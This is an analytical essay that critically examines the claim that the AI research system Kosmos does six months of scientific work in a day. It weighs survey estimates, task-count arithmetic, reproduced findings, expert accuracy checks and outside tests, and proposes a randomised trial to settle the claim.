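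*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. Most of the period predates AI assistants, and "AI" here includes earlier machine-learning methods, so these figures do not measure the uplift from systems like Claude Science. The gap may also arise partly because productive scientists adopt new methods sooner.

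Hao and colleagues also found that the range of topics under study shrank by 4.6% as scientists adopted AI, and that scientists engaged 22% less with one another's work. AI drew them towards areas that already had plenty of data. A field can therefore explore less even as its individual scientists publish more, and surveys of personal productivity would not detect this.

Laboratory science also has delays that no assistant can remove by writing code or text. If an animal experiment takes six months and the analysis takes two, making the analysis eight times as fast shortens the project from 8 months to 6.25, an overall speedup of 1.28 times. The laboratory could use the time saved to start more projects, but only if it has the animals, equipment and money to run them.

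## A full check of the claim that Kosmos does six months of research in a day

In November 2025, Edison Scientific launched Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data and searches the literature with little human help. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote in the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, that test users estimated the system could do in one day what would take them six months. The estimate shocked even the developers, who gave their reasons for believing it.

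The technical report *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens in a run. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel, and in each task an AI agent either analyses the data or searches for papers. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which it uses to plan the next cycle. A run lasts up to 12 hours and includes, on average, 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches that cover about 1,500 papers in total. It ends with three or four short reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

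### What the six months measure

The questionnaire asked scientists to assume that their laboratory had received the data on January 1 and to estimate how long it would typically take, without AI tools, to generate findings like those in the report. They answered in calendar time and separately estimated how many full-time staff would work on the project. Mitchener and colleagues report an average of 6.14 months of research, but don't say whether they combined the two answers. Six calendar months would be three person-months of work for one person working half-time, but twelve for two people working full-time.

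The six-month figure is a speed uplift on new tasks, because it estimates how long Kosmos's findings would have taken by hand. Nobody asked whether the laboratory would have spent six months on them. The estimate also leaves out data collection, which Kosmos can't speed up.

The "day" leaves out the work people do before and after a run. A run produces 75 to 100 claims, about 25 per report, and Mitchener and colleagues write that picking out the valuable discoveries takes experts a lot of time. If checking takes two hours per claim, or about 175 hours in total, and preparing the data takes another 40, the scientist still has to work about 215 hours. If the 6.14 months are full-time work, they come to 1,068 hours, which is 89 times as long as the 12-hour run but only about five times as long as the scientist's remaining work.

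### Seven estimates

The average comes from seven scientists. Each supplied an objective, Edison ran Kosmos for them, and they estimated the time after seeing the output. The standard deviation of their answers was 2.49 months. For a sample of seven, the 95% interval is

6.14 ± 2.45 × 2.49/√7,

or about 3.8 to 8.4 months. The choice of average matters little here, since the geometric mean would be about 5.7 if the answers are spread evenly in ratio terms. The interval doesn't allow for any bias that the seven shared.

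These scientists had chosen to test an AI research tool and had data that suited it. The developers don't say how many other users they asked. The technical report credits ten of its authors, including an Edison employee, with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output. The report doesn't specify which of them estimated times and which judged accuracy, but some of the raters probably had a stake in the result.

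Hindsight could have biased the estimates in either direction. A scientist who has just read the answer may forget the dead ends and underestimate the time needed to reach it. Others may be impressed by the amount of analysis and overestimate the time, as people often do when they judge how much time AI has saved them. The scientists were first asked how long a similar claim of their own had taken once they had the data. This is a sensible way to remind them of a real project, but it may also have pulled their estimates towards calendar time that included teaching and other work.

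The scientists also rated output from shorter runs. Their time estimates roughly doubled between 5 cycles and 20, and Rodriques and Hinks say the evaluation of the shorter runs was blinded. They don't explain what the blinding concealed, but presumably raters didn't know how long each run had been. If so, they couldn't give a run a higher estimate just because they knew it was longer. Blinding could not correct an exaggeration that affected every estimate equally, so the six-month figure could still be wrong.

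Rodriques and Hinks describe the relationship between cycles and estimated time as linear. But if 20 cycles are worth 6.14 months and 5 cycles are worth half that, a straight line through the two points gives about two months of work for a run with no cycles. Either the first few cycles are worth much more than later ones, or raters rarely give a professional-looking report a very low estimate.

The survey had no control group. Nobody timed scientists working from the same data and objective without Kosmos, so the six-month figure is a guess at how long the work would have taken them.

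### Counting papers and analyses

The developers made a second estimate by adding up the tasks in a run. They assumed that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one data analysis:

1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 = 375 + 332 = 707 hours.

At 40 hours a week, or 174 a month, this is 4.1 months. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes a scientist would do everything Kosmos did. Like the count of agent-hours at OpenAI, it measures the input to research rather than the output.

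A scientist who knows the field would skip most of the papers and many of the analyses. Someone who reads 150 papers and runs 40 analyses at the same speed needs about 118 hours, or three weeks. The technical report gives some support for this low estimate. Each of the three or four final reports draws on eight or nine agent tasks, so together they use 24 to 36 of the roughly 200 tasks in a run. A person would have followed some dead ends too, so the right number of tasks is probably higher than that, but it could be far below 200.

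The times per task are also uncertain. Fifteen minutes is quick for reading a full paper. The two hours for an analysis match METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle, which are weak evidence of how long a biologist would take. The table shows how much these assumptions affect the estimate.

| Work a scientist would do | Time per paper | Time per analysis | Total hours | Months |
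|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 papers, 166 analyses | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 707 | 4.1 |
| 150 papers, 40 analyses | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 118 | 0.7 |
| 150 papers, 40 analyses | 1 hour | 8 hours | 470 | 2.7 |
| 1,500 papers, 166 analyses | 1 hour | 8 hours | 2,828 | 16.3 |

An estimate that can range from three weeks to sixteen months does little to confirm the survey, but it makes it unlikely that a run does only a day or two of a scientist's work.

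### Three findings that people had already made

The developers' best evidence is that Kosmos reproduced the core of three earlier human findings, each in a single run. The findings were about changes in the brain chemistry of cooled mice, the effect of humidity on solar cell manufacturing, and the statistical patterns of connections between neurons. Each had originally taken about four months of work. This comparison is the closest thing in the study to a control group, because people did the original work without Kosmos.

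Rodriques and Hinks raise the main doubt themselves when they ask what fraction of their time the scientists spent on each finding during those months. A finding took two months of work if the scientists spent half their time on it, and one month if they spent a quarter.

Kosmos also started from work that people had already done. For the study of neurons, it received measurements from eight datasets that the original team had already converted to a common format. Its instructions were to find universal principles linking those measurements, so people had already decided what was worth measuring and comparing. In the mouse study, Kosmos was told that the treatment protected the brain only when the animals were cold. Some of the original four months may have gone into that earlier work.

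The runs may not have been first attempts either. The instructions for the solar-cell data include a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated one of the performance measures. The developers don't report how many known findings Kosmos failed to reproduce, or how many runs the successes took. If Kosmos finds the known answer in one run out of three, a user who doesn't know the answer would have to check three sets of reports.

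Kosmos's results matched the original work closely but not completely. In the mouse study, nine of its top fifteen substances were also in the original list, and its estimates of the changes were almost identical to the original ones. In the study of neurons, it found the two main patterns but wrongly rejected the similarity between species because it used an unsuitable test. A preprint of that study was already online, so it might have been in the training data of the models behind Kosmos. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with older models and got the same two patterns, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

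### How much of the output was right

To test accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Experts judged 79.4% of the statements to be supported, but this share varied widely by type of statement.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 76% to 95% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 68% to 96% |
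| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 80% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 72% to 87% |

The intervals treat the statements as independent. They should be wider, because all 102 came from just three reports.

The announcement says that 79.4% of Kosmos's *conclusions* are accurate. But conclusions are mostly interpretations, and experts supported only 58% of those. The experts were told to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct, so the 58% doesn't account for errors in the underlying analysis. If an interpretation rests on one analysis and the errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%.

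The instructions told the experts that they were judging an AI system. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited, and had to do their own analysis or search. This was a good precaution, and it caught real errors. For example, one expert found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look strong.

Another part of the procedure may have raised the score. When experts answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the developers clarified it and asked for a definite answer. Users don't get this help with vague claims. The test also contained no human-written statements, so we can't tell whether 79.4% is better or worse than a typical draft by a doctoral student would score.

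Kosmos's findings can also be accurate but useless. Rodriques and Hinks warn that it often pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant findings, and that this becomes more likely in longer runs. They often run it several times on the same objective to see different lines of research. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, the team found the report after 8 cycles more coherent than the one after 35. They rewrote the titles and summaries of the earlier discoveries by hand before generating the final report. The survey included a question about how many findings were valuable, but its question about time covered findings like those in the whole report, including any that were wrong or unimportant.

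### Tests after the launch

Two outside groups have since tested Kosmos's findings, though neither measured how much time it saves. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared each proposed gene or group of genes with thousands chosen at random from the same data. They judged one hypothesis false, one uncertain and one partly well supported.

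The false claim linked the activity of DNA repair genes to a later response in four cell types. About 76% of random groups of genes showed a link at least as strong. Four cell types are too few to refute the idea, and far too few to justify Kosmos presenting it as a discovery.

The best-supported claim was that a gene called CDO1 predicts part of the response in breast cancer cells. Only 0.39% of random genes predicted the response as well as CDO1 did. But Kosmos had proposed CDO1 after analysing the same data. At that rate, about 78 of 20,000 genes would pass this test, so a search through all of them would almost certainly find one. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that the hypotheses should ideally be tested on new data.

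In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave Kosmos two research problems. The first was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. Kosmos ran for about eight hours and produced a convincing report, but it missed two important datasets and treated two nearly identical ones as independent. When the team gave it a dataset they had prepared, one of its analyses resembled theirs but scored 0.51, where guessing would score 0.5. The team's models scored 0.61 to 0.63.

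On the second problem, predicting properties of possible drugs, Kosmos beat the human expert on two of three measures. Gulluoglu and colleagues note that Kosmos reported several scores for each property, which makes it tempting to pick the highest. Still, Kosmos did well when it had a complete dataset and a clear target, and badly when it had to find the right data itself. A laboratory that needs Kosmos to find the data might have to redo much of the work, which would offset some of the claimed six months.

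There is still little laboratory evidence. In November 2025, Rodriques and Hinks said that experiments were under way to test several discoveries, including one about why certain neurons become vulnerable with age. The researchers had already found the same pattern in other mouse and human data, mostly by having Edison's own analysis agent repeat the test. No results from the experiments seem to have been published. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) announced a *Nature* paper that included laboratory work, but that paper appears to be about Robin, an earlier system.

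White and colleagues now call the version from November 2025 "Legacy Kosmos". Scientists can discuss the approach with its replacement, which responds to feedback during the work. The new version may well save more time, but we can't estimate how much from the old survey.

### The strongest supported claim and a study to test the rest

The evidence suggests that, given well-prepared data and a clear objective, Kosmos could do in half a day reading and analysis that would probably take a scientist weeks and possibly months. It sometimes reached the main finding of a real project, but about a fifth of the statements tested were wrong, and experts still had to find out which. The six-month figure comes from what seven early users believed, and no one has measured it.

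A randomised trial could fully check the claim. Laboratories would submit new datasets with written objectives, and a coin toss would decide whether a scientist analysed each one with Kosmos or without AI. The scientists would log all their working hours, including preparation, checking and failed runs. Timing would stop only when reviewers who did not know whether Kosmos had been used accepted a finding as valuable and it held up in data that the organisers had kept back.

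If the logarithm of the hours varies between projects with a standard deviation of 1, the trial needs seven projects per group to detect a fivefold uplift and 34 to detect a twofold one, by the rule of thumb for trial size. Seven unaided projects of about six months each would take about 43 months of work. To save money, the organisers could stop every project after two months and compare how many in each group had produced an accepted finding. If the users were right, few scientists without Kosmos would have one by then.
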